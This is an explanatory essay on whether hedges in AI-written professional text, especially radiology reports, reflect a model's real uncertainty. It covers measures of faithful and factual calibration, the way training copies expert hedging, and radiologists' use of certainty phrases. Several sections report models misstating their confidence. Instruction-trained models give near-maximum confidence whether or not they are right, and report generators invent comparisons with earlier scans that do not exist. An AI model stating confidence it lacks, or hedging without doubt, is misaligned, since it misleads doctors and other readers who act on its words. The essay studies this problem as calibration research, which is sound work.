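# Professional hedging in AI writing and whether it reflects real uncertainty

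## When is a hedge honest, and when is it only style?

Hedging is the use of words that weaken a claim or the writer's commitment to it. It is common in professional writing, where a shadow on a scan "may represent" a tumour or a clause in a contract "arguably" applies. Writers hedge because they are unsure, but also out of habit, courtesy or fear of being sued. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many tools that draft professional documents, pick up these phrases by learning to predict text that people wrote. The phrases may not reflect any uncertainty in the model. A model may hedge a claim it would repeat every time, or firmly state one it would contradict on the next attempt.

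A radiologist and an AI model can both write "pneumonia cannot be excluded" about the same hazy chest film. Whether the sentence is honest in each case depends on what the writer believes.

A radiologist's statement that pneumonia remains possible is literally true of almost any hazy film. It is true whether the radiologist thinks pneumonia is almost certain or thinks it is a remote chance and adds the line in case of a lawsuit. The radiologist isn't lying in either case, but the doctor deciding about antibiotics needs to know how likely the radiologist thinks pneumonia is.

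### What a hedge does

*Hedging*, a survey by Markkanen and Schröder, traces the linguistic term "hedge" back at least to a 1972 article by George Lakoff, who was interested in how words like "rather" and "largely" make a category more or less fuzzy. *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982) applied the idea to conversations among doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit. It found a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself, not only about the emotional and ethical side of the work. The doctors hedged about once every fifteen seconds, a figure van Elswyk cites in *Hedged testimony*, a philosophical account of what hedging does for a listener.

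Prince and colleagues distinguished two kinds of hedge. Approximators make the content of a claim less precise, as in "His feet were sort of blue". Shields leave the content unchanged but lower the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". Some shields report a weak state of mind ("I suspect"), while others report weak grounds ("apparently", "it's possible"). Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, call these attitudinal and evidential hedges.

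"Cannot be excluded" looks like a statement about the evidence, because it reports what the film is consistent with and omits the radiologist's opinion. It is also passive, so it doesn't identify the radiologist as the person who can't exclude the diagnosis. Markkanen and Schröder count passives and other agentless constructions among the hedging devices of scientific prose because the reader can't tell who is responsible for the claim.

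Wording alone can't always show whether a sentence is a hedge. The linguist John Skelton objected that the split between approximators and shields holds up only in the abstract, when sentences are considered apart from how people use them. An example from Benton and van Elswyk shows a similar problem with any list of hedging words. "Jane probably left the party" is a hedge if the question was who left, but a full-strength claim about a probability if the question was who *probably* left. The same is true of the radiology sentence. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is a hedge if the referring doctor asked, "Does she have pneumonia?", but a plain no if the doctor asked, "Can you rule out pneumonia on this film?" Anyone who counts hedges by searching for phrases, in human reports or in a model's, will count both kinds of answer as hedges.

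Writers also hedge to protect themselves. Politeness is the motive linguists discuss most, with fear of being proved wrong close behind. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026), a guide for radiologists, uses "hedging" only for this self-protection, quoting a definition of it as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment", and treats the proper expression of uncertainty as something else. McCoubrie adds that there is evidence the evasion doesn't protect anyone from liability. Linguists use the word for both, and the two can be hard to tell apart because they can have the same wording.

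van Elswyk offers a way to tell them apart in principle. On his account, a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true. "Jane left, I believe, but I don't know" sounds fine, whereas "Jane left, I believe; indeed, I know she did" sounds odd, which suggests that knowledge is what the hedge steps back from. Without hedges, someone who didn't quite know would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. Hedging is the way out, and both sides gain from it: the speaker still gets to inform, and the hearer gets the information with its risk marked. He argues that self-protection can't be what hedging is *for*, even if people use it that way all the time. A hearer gains nothing from a speaker who is merely ducking blame, and hearers who gained nothing would stop paying attention.

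Van Elswyk proposes a rule, the positional norm, that speakers should use a sentence only if they are in the epistemic position it signals. Speakers must know p to state it outright. To say "probably p", they must find p probable, and to say "it is possible that p", they need only find it possible. The rule forbids passing off a guess as knowledge, but it permits strategic hedging, because someone who knows a thing also thinks it and so may say "I think". Such hedging is easy to do and very hard to catch, since the speaker can always claim honest doubt. It leaves the hearer worse off, entitled to believe only as firmly as the speaker's words suggest. In a footnote, van Elswyk concedes that the practice still misleads, because a weak phrase implies that the speaker had nothing stronger to offer.

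That footnote matters a lot for radiology, where almost every "cannot be excluded" is honest by the norm alone. Under the stricter standard, the phrase is honest only if pneumonia is possible and the phrase hides no firmer view the radiologist holds for or against it.

### What stands in for belief in a model

All of this assumes a speaker who knows, thinks or guesses. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model does any of these, and researchers who measure hedging mostly set the question aside. They use intrinsic confidence, which is how strongly a model favours a claim, estimated from its behaviour or internal state rather than its wording. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines this in terms of behaviour. "I am confident" is honest if the model would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain"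 is honest if it would be likely to give a conflicting one.

The usual estimate follows directly from that, and its name is sampling consistency. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put a question to a model, extracted the claim from its answer, and then drew 20 more answers to the same question. Their estimate is the share of those answers that do not contradict the claim:

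confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ number of answers drawn)

If the claim is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, then "I think he was born in 1961" agrees with it and "Probably 1955" contradicts it. Hedges in the repeated answers don't count. For the hazy film, if a model writes twenty more reports, with the usual randomness in its wording, and twelve contradict the pneumonia claim by describing clear lungs, its intrinsic confidence in pneumonia is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4.

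Two choices can distort the score. The first is whether to count the hedge as part of the claim. Without the hedge, the claim is that the patient has pneumonia. If the hedge is included, a model that produces the stock line every time scores a perfect 1.0, which shows only that it repeats the phrase and gives no information about whether the patient has pneumonia. The second is how to score reports that don't mention pneumonia, as some of the twenty may not. A count of contradictions treats those as agreement, while *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scores a case that the judge cannot decide as half. This hardly arises in one-line trivia answers, but in a long report it could change the score a good deal.

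Sampling is also only one way to estimate a model's intrinsic confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. One estimator uses hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it writes), one uses the probabilities the model gives to candidate next words, and one uses resampling. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, the average estimates were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. Some of that spread may come from scaling, since the word-probability score has to be compressed to fit between 0 and 1. Still, Gani and colleagues advise caution about any conclusion that rests on a single estimator, and that seems right.

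A model's verbalized confidence is the confidence it states in its output, either as a number ("80% sure") or as a phrase ("probably"). Researchers have to convert a phrase to a number before they can compare it with anything else. For this purpose, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the claim based on the text alone. Because readers differ, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a sentence's confidence as a spread of probabilities across readers rather than a single value. I would guess that the spread for "cannot be excluded" is wide.

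In practice, a second language model does the scoring in place of a human reader, and its scores depend heavily on its instructions. Liu and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of 0.67 using their own instructions, but only 0.21 using those from the 2024 paper.

### Two tests that can disagree

Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence a text conveys and the model's intrinsic confidence. For a single claim, the score is 1 minus the distance between the two:

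faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose readers take "pneumonia cannot be excluded" to mean a 30% chance. If the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.4, the sentence scores 0.9. If all twenty repeated reports had found pneumonia, the intrinsic confidence would be 1.0 and the same sentence would score 0.3 because the hedge is unnecessary. If the model with a confidence of 0.4 instead wrote "There is pneumonia", which readers take to mean a 95% chance, the sentence would score 0.45 because it lacks a hedge.

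Factual calibration compares a model's stated confidence with the truth, regardless of the model's inner state. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. Researchers group claims by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of claims that were true, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 100 claims. It states 60 of them with 90% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are true, so the gap is 0.1. It states the other 40 with 30% confidence, and 20 of those (50%) are true, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

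Put the two tests side by side and there are four cases.

| Model | Sentence | Faithful? | Factually calibrated if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | Firm: "There is pneumonia" | Yes | such claims are nearly always true |
| Sure | Hedged: "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" | No: unnecessary hedging | pneumonia turns up about as often as readers of the phrase expect |
| Unsure | Firm: "There is pneumonia" | No: lack of hedging | such claims are nearly always true |
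| Unsure | Hedged: "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" | Yes, if the hedge is about as weak as the confidence | pneumonia turns up about as often as readers of the phrase expect |

The last column depends on the wording and the patients, not on the model's confidence, so a model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model finds pneumonia in all twenty samples for each film, states the diagnosis firmly, and is wrong on four films in ten. It is perfectly faithful but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and only better knowledge will correct them.

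A model could write "probably pneumonia" on every film and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, if readers take "probably" to mean 60% and 60% of the patients have pneumonia. But if its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 on half the films and 0.2 on the other half, its stated confidence differs from its intrinsic confidence by 0.4 on every film, and the hedge hides a distinction that a doctor could have used. Calibration and faithfulness can also conflict in practice. Liu and colleagues found that methods that tune confidence to accuracy can make faithfulness worse.

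Of the two, faithfulness is closer to honesty. Van Elswyk separates the risk that a speaker is only guessing, which a hedge should flag, from the risk that the speaker is bad at judging the evidence, which no wording can fix. Faithful calibration concerns the first risk, but a patient has good reason to care about both.

Hedges also have a practical use. A model that can only answer or decline has to withhold good answers to avoid giving bad ones, a choice much like the one between silence and pretence that van Elswyk describes for people. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, with confidence scores about as informative as those in the published literature, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Hedging lets a model keep those answers, provided the hedges vary with its confidence.

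### Inherited hedges and inherited firmness

An inherited hedge is one that a model writes because expert texts of that kind contain it, whatever the model's own confidence. When a model inherits "pneumonia cannot be excluded" from radiology reports, any doubt behind the phrase belonged to radiologists looking at other patients' films. A model can also inherit a firm tone, writing flatly because texts of that kind are flat. "Heart size is normal" is as much a stock line as the pneumonia phrase, and a model can produce it just as easily when its repeated reports on the same film disagree about the heart.

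Both definitions depend on what caused the hedge, so they are hard to apply. An inherited hedge may happen to be attached to a claim the model is unsure of, and then it will look faithful. Because no single report can show whether a hedge is faithful or inherited, the evidence has to come from patterns across many reports.

The most direct pattern is within one kind of document. Sort a model's claims by sampling consistency and see where the phrase falls. If it is as common on claims that the model repeats twenty times out of twenty as on claims it contradicts half the time, that counts for inheritance. If it thins out steadily as confidence rises, that counts against. A further check is to keep the film and change the document, asking for a formal report and then for a brief note to a colleague. A hedge that vanishes while the repeated findings stay the same was following the genre. (The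 findings do need measuring again, because a new instruction can shift them too.)

A low faithfulness score is weaker evidence of uninformative hedging than it looks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that a model could use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so the word would be informative to a reader who knew how the model used it. They test for this by averaging the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contain a given phrase, and checking whether different phrases have clearly different averages that hold from one task to the next. If they don't, the choice of phrase gives a reader little information on any interpretation.

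A hedge may also reflect the quality of the image. Radiologists have good reason to be careful with hazy images, and a model could learn when they hedge as well as the phrase they use. It would then write "cannot be excluded" about hazy images, even when its sampled answers all agree, and leave the phrase out for clear ones. Calling that hedge mere style would be a mistake, because it would be a decent guide to the quality of the evidence despite being a poor guide to the model's confidence. Researchers can test for this by varying the image quality and checking whether the model's use of the phrase changes.

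If a model contradicts itself from sample to sample in equally firm sentences, it is hedging too little, but the contradictions don't show why. To attribute the firm tone to the genre, one would also want to see the same model soften its wording, at the same level of confidence, in kinds of text where experts usually hedge. If it is just as blunt there, the firm tone is general to the model and must come from something other than one profession's conventions.

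## How does training on expert writing teach a model to hedge?

At each training step, a language model is given the beginning of a human-written document (and, for a radiology model, the film) and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the word the author wrote. No step checks whether the model is sure of anything.

### The arithmetic of a copied hedge

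Take one choice, whether to hedge a finding or state it flatly. Call everything the model has to go on x. Suppose that radiologists who face x hedge a share r of the time, and that the model gives hedging a probability q. Its average penalty is then:

penalty = −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q equals r. If radiologists hedge 42% of the time, a model that gives hedging a probability of 0.42 has an average penalty of 0.68. At 0.2 the penalty is 0.81, and at 0.9 it is 1.38. So the best the model can do is to hedge exactly as often as the experts do. (A real hedge is usually several words long, but the penalties for the words add up to the penalty for the phrase, so the result is the same.)

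The experts' rate mixes hedges that come from doubt with hedges that come from habit. Writing h for a hedge and d for the expert's state, in doubt or not:

p(h | x) = Σ_d p(h | d, x) · p(d | x)

The right side of the equation multiplies how often experts hedge when in doubt by how often they are in doubt, does the same for the cases where they are sure, and adds the two. Every term describes the experts, so the model's own doubt doesn't enter the calculation. An unsure model does split its probability between "pneumonia" and "clear lungs", but that split shows up only when someone samples the report again, so a reader with one report can't see it.

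Suppose radiologists read 1,000 films and are in doubt about 200 of them. They hedge on 90% of the doubtful films (180) and, out of habit or fear of a lawsuit, on 30% of the other 800 (240). That makes 420 hedges, or 42% of all films, and only 43% of those hedges reflect doubt. Unhedged statements are much more informative, because the radiologists doubted only 20 of those 580 films. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will also hedge on 42% of films, but the 43% measures how often the radiologists were in doubt when they hedged, not how often the model is.

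### Why a copied hedge can still be useful

A hedge copied from radiologists may still turn up more often where the model is wrong, because the hazy films that are hard for radiologists to read are often hard for models too.

The formula leaves room for this, because p(d | x) changes with the film. Split the invented films into two kinds and suppose that the model is wrong more often on the hazy ones:

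| | 200 hazy films | 800 clear films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts are in doubt | 60% | 10% |
| Experts hedge, and so does the model | 66% | 36% |
| Model is wrong | 40% | 10% |

There are still 200 doubtful films and 420 hedges in total, but the model is now wrong on 19% of the films where it hedges and 14% of those where it doesn't. A hedge therefore gives some information about whether the model is wrong, but not much, because the experts also hedge out of habit. If the same experts hedged only when in doubt, the error rates would be 28% and 13%.

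The software settings also matter. A model set to write only the most likely wording would hedge on every hazy film, where the chance of a hedge is 66%, and on no clear film, where the chance is 36%. Its hedges would be quite useful. But if radiologists hedged on half the cases they were sure of, the chance on clear films would rise to 54%, and the same model would hedge on every film.

A model may even come to use its own uncertainty to predict when a radiologist will hedge. If whatever makes the model uncertain between two findings also predicts the radiologist's hedging, training will strengthen the link between that source of uncertainty and hedging, but only as far as it helps to predict the radiologist.

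Much depends on how far the findings that are hard for experts are also hard for the model. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with radiologists on 478 emergency patients, using same-day CT scans as the check. The radiologists and all five models missed every one of ten cases of miliary nodules, a scatter of tiny spots that a plain film shows poorly. But radiologists reported seven of nine collapsed lungs, while the model Lingshu reported none and MedGemma reported two. This evidence is indirect, because missing a finding is different from being unsure of it, and nine cases is a small sample. Still, a model that learns to hedge from people who find collapsed lungs easy to see is unlikely to hedge about them, even if it misses them as Lingshu did.

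Training can also teach a model to hedge when it doesn't know something, if someone chooses the examples for that purpose. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studied fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller set of examples. It found that when a model gets a question beyond its knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses it learned for unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. If those responses were "I don't know", the model will tend to say that. Expert reports aren't matched to what the model knows. If a radiologist writes firmly about a faint shadow that the model can't make out, the model will probably learn to write firmly about things it can't make out.

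### Comparisons with scans that don't exist

It is hard to prove that a model has copied a hedge without the doubt behind it, because a model's doubt is hard to measure. Copied wording is easier to detect in radiology reports. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one and write that the heart is "unchanged" or "stable". If a model that sees only one X-ray writes the same thing, we can tell that it made no comparison without estimating its inner state.

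Models write these comparisons anyway. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) traced the problem to the training text. They searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of more than 220,000 chest X-ray reports, for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "again", and found at least one in 76% of the reports. That figure overstates the share of reports with true comparisons, because "change" also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes". But comparisons are clearly routine in these reports, so a model that matches the experts' rate will make them routinely too.

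If copying is the cause, removing the phrases from the training text should remove them from the output. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) tested this with references to earlier reports, which an automatic search found in 43.0% of the reports its model wrote. After the researchers deleted sentences containing these references from the training reports and restarted training, the references fell by 99.8%, while a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. This is very direct evidence of copying, although the researchers used the same search tool for deleting and counting, so comparisons in wording it doesn't recognise could have survived unnoticed.

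A later result seems to contradict it. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model they had trained by next-word prediction, which mentioned earlier exams in 52% of its reports. They used GPT-4 to remove such mentions from nearly 20,000 training reports and fine-tuned the model on the edited reports. This did not reduce the share, which was 56% afterward. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and the share fell to between 21% and 27%.

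Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove the habit. Their own counts suggest a simpler reading. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, so the "cleaned" reports still contained more than one such line each on average, and a model trained to imitate them had little reason to stop. (Some of their prompts also included the original report's comparison section, which is a strong hint that an earlier exam existed.)

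Editing the training text has its own risks, because stock phrases sit close together. Ramesh and colleagues built a program that deletes references to earlier scans. One of their reports described a spot that might be an after-effect of radiation, though returning cancer could not be ruled out. The program cut the harmless explanation, apparently because it contained the word "changes", and left a garbled line in which malignancy "cannot be excluded".

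The problem has shrunk since 2022 but hasn't gone away. Lim and colleagues gave each of their five models one frontal film, and three radiologists marked any content that could not have come from that film, including comparisons, patient history and measurements. They marked such content in 17.4% of readings for the worst model, MAIRA-2, and in 0.3% for the best, a commercial system called AIRead. Two of the study's senior authors hold shares in AIRead's maker, though a colleague without ties to the company handled the data. One report by the model MedVersa mentioned communication with a physician, which a radiologist would add after phoning a colleague.

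A model can likewise repeat an expert's hedge without the doubt that justified it. How often this happens is a separate question, because a model may actually have doubts, whereas it has no earlier scan.

### Where certainty words come from

Outside medicine, the early evidence on copied certainty came from trivia questions. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's" to the end of a question and had GPT-3 fill in the answer. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after hedges.

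To find out why, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange portion of a large public collection of training text. People asking questions used phrases that sound certain more often than people answering them. "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "it could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. When the researchers read a sample of questions containing "I'm sure", they often found lines like "I'm sure it's a simple error", where the writer is admitting ignorance. In the answers, "I think" was often just a polite way to give an instruction.

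A model trained on such text learns who uses a phrase and in what setting, which may have little to do with the phrase's dictionary meaning. This fits the formula above, except that the motive is courtesy rather than fear of lawsuits. But the link between the counts and the drop in accuracy is a correlation, and Zhou and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation. The effect was also smaller in a stronger model. On one set of trivia questions, the accuracy gap between hedges and expressions of certainty was about eight points for GPT-3 and three for GPT-4.

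Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace models' stated confidence to particular training documents, using models whose training text is public. They had each model answer a question and then state the probability that its answer was right. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They then estimated which set had more influence on the stated probability by measuring how closely the changes to the model from training on each document would match those from training on the finished exchange.

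If a model bases its confidence on the subject matter, the first set should win more of the pairwise comparisons than generic talk about confidence. It did for two models with 7 billion parameters, by ratios of 1.42 and 1.16. For the larger OLMo2-13B, the ratio was 0.78, so the generic talk won more often.

That suggests empty mimicry but isn't strong evidence of it. When Xia and colleagues averaged the influence scores instead of counting wins, the result for the 13B model reversed. Their search also matches words rather than meanings, so it can miss relevant documents. And any model has to learn somewhere what a stated probability looks like, so learning the form from generic text doesn't stop it from choosing the number sensibly.

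### Preference training pushes towards firm wording

Most chatbots get further training after they learn to predict the next word. Usually, people next compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

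In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer exam questions and express how sure they were. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while their counterparts trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

A public reward model showed the same bias. Given questions about capital cities with answers in various wordings, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. The human choices used to train it showed only a slight bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in rejected texts, so people slightly preferred texts with neither kind of marker.

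Readers treat an answer with no expression of certainty or doubt as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2024), people relied on such answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm sure".

RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In that setup, such a bias acts as a fixed bonus for firm wording, which multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor everywhere. The size of the factor depends on how large the bonus is compared with the penalty. If the factor were 0.37, a figure chosen only for illustration, the hedging rate in the invented films example would fall from 66% to 42% on hazy films and from 36% to 17% on clear ones. This calculation does not depend on the model's doubt either. Preference training would help only if the bonus depended on whether the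 model was likely to be right, for example because raters checked the answers and marked down confident mistakes. Some methods do this deliberately by rewarding calibration.

Newer results agree, at least for small models. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to state their confidence as a number. The instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave about 88% on average, while the versions trained only to predict the next word averaged from 19% to 67%, depending on the model and the questions. Instruction training combines several methods, so the increase can't be attributed to human preferences alone. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models of similar size, when asked simply for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time,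 whether or not their answers are correct.

The surviving hedges may still be informative. In the exam-question experiment, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time. It is alarming that nearly half of the confident answers were wrong, but the wording did help distinguish better answers from worse ones. The chatbots were mostly responding to requests to express their certainty, so the experiment didn't directly test the stock phrases in professional documents.

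### A separate internal feature for uncertain wording

If a model learns hedging as a matter of wording, it might represent hedged wording separately from its actual uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They gave models trivia questions and had another model rate how uncertain each answer sounded. They then took the questions with the most and least hedged answers and recorded the model's hidden states (its internal numbers) at the last word of each question, before it had written any answer. The difference between the two groups' averages gave a direction in the space of those numbers.

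Ji and colleagues found that adding this direction to the hidden states made the wording of answers more hedged, and subtracting it made the wording firmer. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on two others.

They measured uncertainty about meaning separately, by sampling several answers, grouping those that meant the same thing, and calculating how widely the answers were spread across the groups. The two measures were only loosely related, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.71 across four models and three sets of questions. The largest model had the highest average correlation, at 0.60.

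The lowest figures overstate the gap. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but because its answers all agree, it scores as having no doubt on the second measure. The correlation of 0.05 comes from a test in which the model declined 43% of the questions. Refusals can't explain the whole gap, though, because Mistral-7B declined only 6% of another set and its correlation there was 0.24.

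Miao and Ungar found a similar separation for confidence stated as a number. They trained one simple predictor to read from the hidden states how often the model would get a question right, and another to read the confidence it would state. Both worked reasonably well but used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence honestly but fails to use it. The geometry alone doesn't quite establish this, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. The stronger evidence is that when they adjusted the stated-confidence signal to match the accuracy signal, the calibration error fell to between a quarter and a seventh of its former size.

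*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a related split in a different task. Predictors that read a model's hidden states could detect when it was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether its final output looked plausible.

Stated confidence can track accuracy. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them give a numerical confidence with each answer. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. Scoring answers by their agreement with three further samples ranked the right answer higher only 77% to 79% of the time, partly because the models sometimes repeated the same mistake in every sample. The models made only nine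 and eight errors, so these percentages are imprecise. They also measure confidence given on request, whereas the writer of a radiology report uses "cannot be excluded" without being asked how sure they are.

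## What do radiologists mean when they write "cannot be excluded"?

Radiologists usually express doubt with a phrase rather than a number, and the doctor who ordered the scan has to guess how unsure they were. Models learn their hedges from these reports, so it matters how unsure radiologists were when they used these phrases.

### How often the phrases turn up

In 2016, radiologists at one academic medical center wrote 370,881 reports, excluding mammograms and a few other kinds of exam. Of these, 159,151 (43%) contained at least one diagnostic certainty phrase, which indicates how sure the radiologist is of a finding. Among CT reports, 68% did.

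*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* covers 5,598 abdominal reports, of which 37% contained a certainty phrase. Not all of these phrases are hedges, because the count includes "diagnostic of" and "represents", which are about as firm as radiology reports get. But firm phrases are rare. Only 6% of the reports with a certainty phrase used "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely", the three phrases whose meanings doctors largely agree on. The most common choices were "likely" and "may represent".

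Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, counted uncertainty terms instead. They searched the impressions (the summaries that busy doctors read first) of 642,569 reports by 171 radiologists at a single center, and found at least one term in 33.8%. To check the search, two radiologists who didn't know how it worked judged whether samples of the impressions expressed uncertainty or hedging. The program's results matched the first reader's judgments on 91% of reports and the second's on 84%. The second reader saw no uncertainty in about a third of the reports that the program had flagged. Because both readers treated "uncertainty or hedging" as a single category, the count can't separate honest doubt from evasion.

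Individual radiologists in this study used uncertainty terms in 20% to 55% of their reports. Some of that range may come from differences in the films they read. Uncertainty terms appeared in 55% of chest imaging reports and 29.5% of general radiology reports, and in 40% of reports on hospital inpatients and 28% of those on outpatients, who are usually less ill. But Callen and colleagues also found wide variation within specialties. Experience didn't explain the variation either, although they could check this for only the 20 busiest radiologists, too few to reveal a modest effect.

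The overall rate of hedging, which a model learns to match, is fairly well known, but the share of those hedges that come from doubt is not.

### What the phrases mean to those who use them

At one academic hospital, 142 of 239 radiologists answered a survey about sixteen common phrases. They chose their preferred phrase for each of six levels of certainty.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share choosing it |
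| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% confident | "consistent with" | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | "highly suggestive of" | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | "most likely" | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | "may represent" | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | "unlikely" | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | "very unlikely" | 40.1% |

Only "may represent" won a majority, and only just. "Cannot be excluded" didn't come first at any level.

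The top row shows that radiologists favour "consistent with" when they have no doubt at all, even though a hazy film can literally be consistent with pneumonia and several other things at once. Custom has made the phrase much stronger than its dictionary meaning. Something similar may have happened to "cannot be excluded", so its real strength has to be measured.

The survey's summary figure is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.217. This statistic compares the disagreement among a group of people with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

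alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.217, the radiologists disagreed about 78% as much as they would have by drawing their answers at random from the same pool.

Some of that disagreement may be harmless. The phrases fell into six clusters of rough synonyms, and a reader loses little if one radiologist writes "possibly" where another writes "may represent". But radiologists also use the same phrase for different probabilities. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) report that 17.6% of surveyed radiologists matched "possibly" with a chance of 10–25%, 16.9% with a chance of 25–75%, and 4.9% with a chance below 5%. A doctor who reads "possibly pneumonia" therefore can't tell whether the radiologist meant a remote chance or an even one.

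*Communication in radiology* describes a cancer center where radiologists and referring physicians, who order the scans, ranked phrases by strength. Individual rankings varied widely, but the two groups' averages were close for many phrases. For "suggestive of", they were 7.8 among radiologists and 7.59 among referring physicians. However, a 2003 survey by Khorasani and colleagues found poor agreement between radiologists and other doctors. Agreement tends to be better for the firmest phrases and for "unlikely". Even when averages are close, an individual doctor may misread what an individual radiologist means.

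These differences matter because doctors act on the wording. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study by Rosenkrantz of how people respond to different descriptions of a chance finding. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for "benign cyst". A radiologist who adds the clause out of habit may unintentionally prompt a follow-up scan.

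### Reasons to hedge other than doubt

Fear of being sued is the motive people mention most readily. For *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, Watkin-Bennett and White (2026) interviewed six sonographers in Britain's National Health Service. Sonographers perform ultrasound scans and often write the reports. All six said that fear of litigation affected how they worked, and many felt pushed towards ambiguous wording. "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive," one said. This is direct testimony that some hedged wording expresses less confidence than the writer has. But the six volunteered through a social media advertisement and weren't radiologists, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is.

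McCoubrie claims that evasive hedging gives no legal protection, citing a 2019 article by Mezrich. He also notes that communication failures are a common cause of radiology lawsuits, often because the radiologist didn't stress that a finding was urgent or unexpected. A vague report seems likely to invite that complaint. But radiologists may still hedge to protect themselves if they mistakenly believe it works.

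McCoubrie prefers radiologists to explain their doubts in the report's conclusion in ordinary language, much as they would when speaking to the referring doctor. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" would become something like "This haze could be pneumonia or just a shallow breath, and a fever would make pneumonia more likely." The second version is no more certain, but it includes the reason for the doubt and what might settle it.

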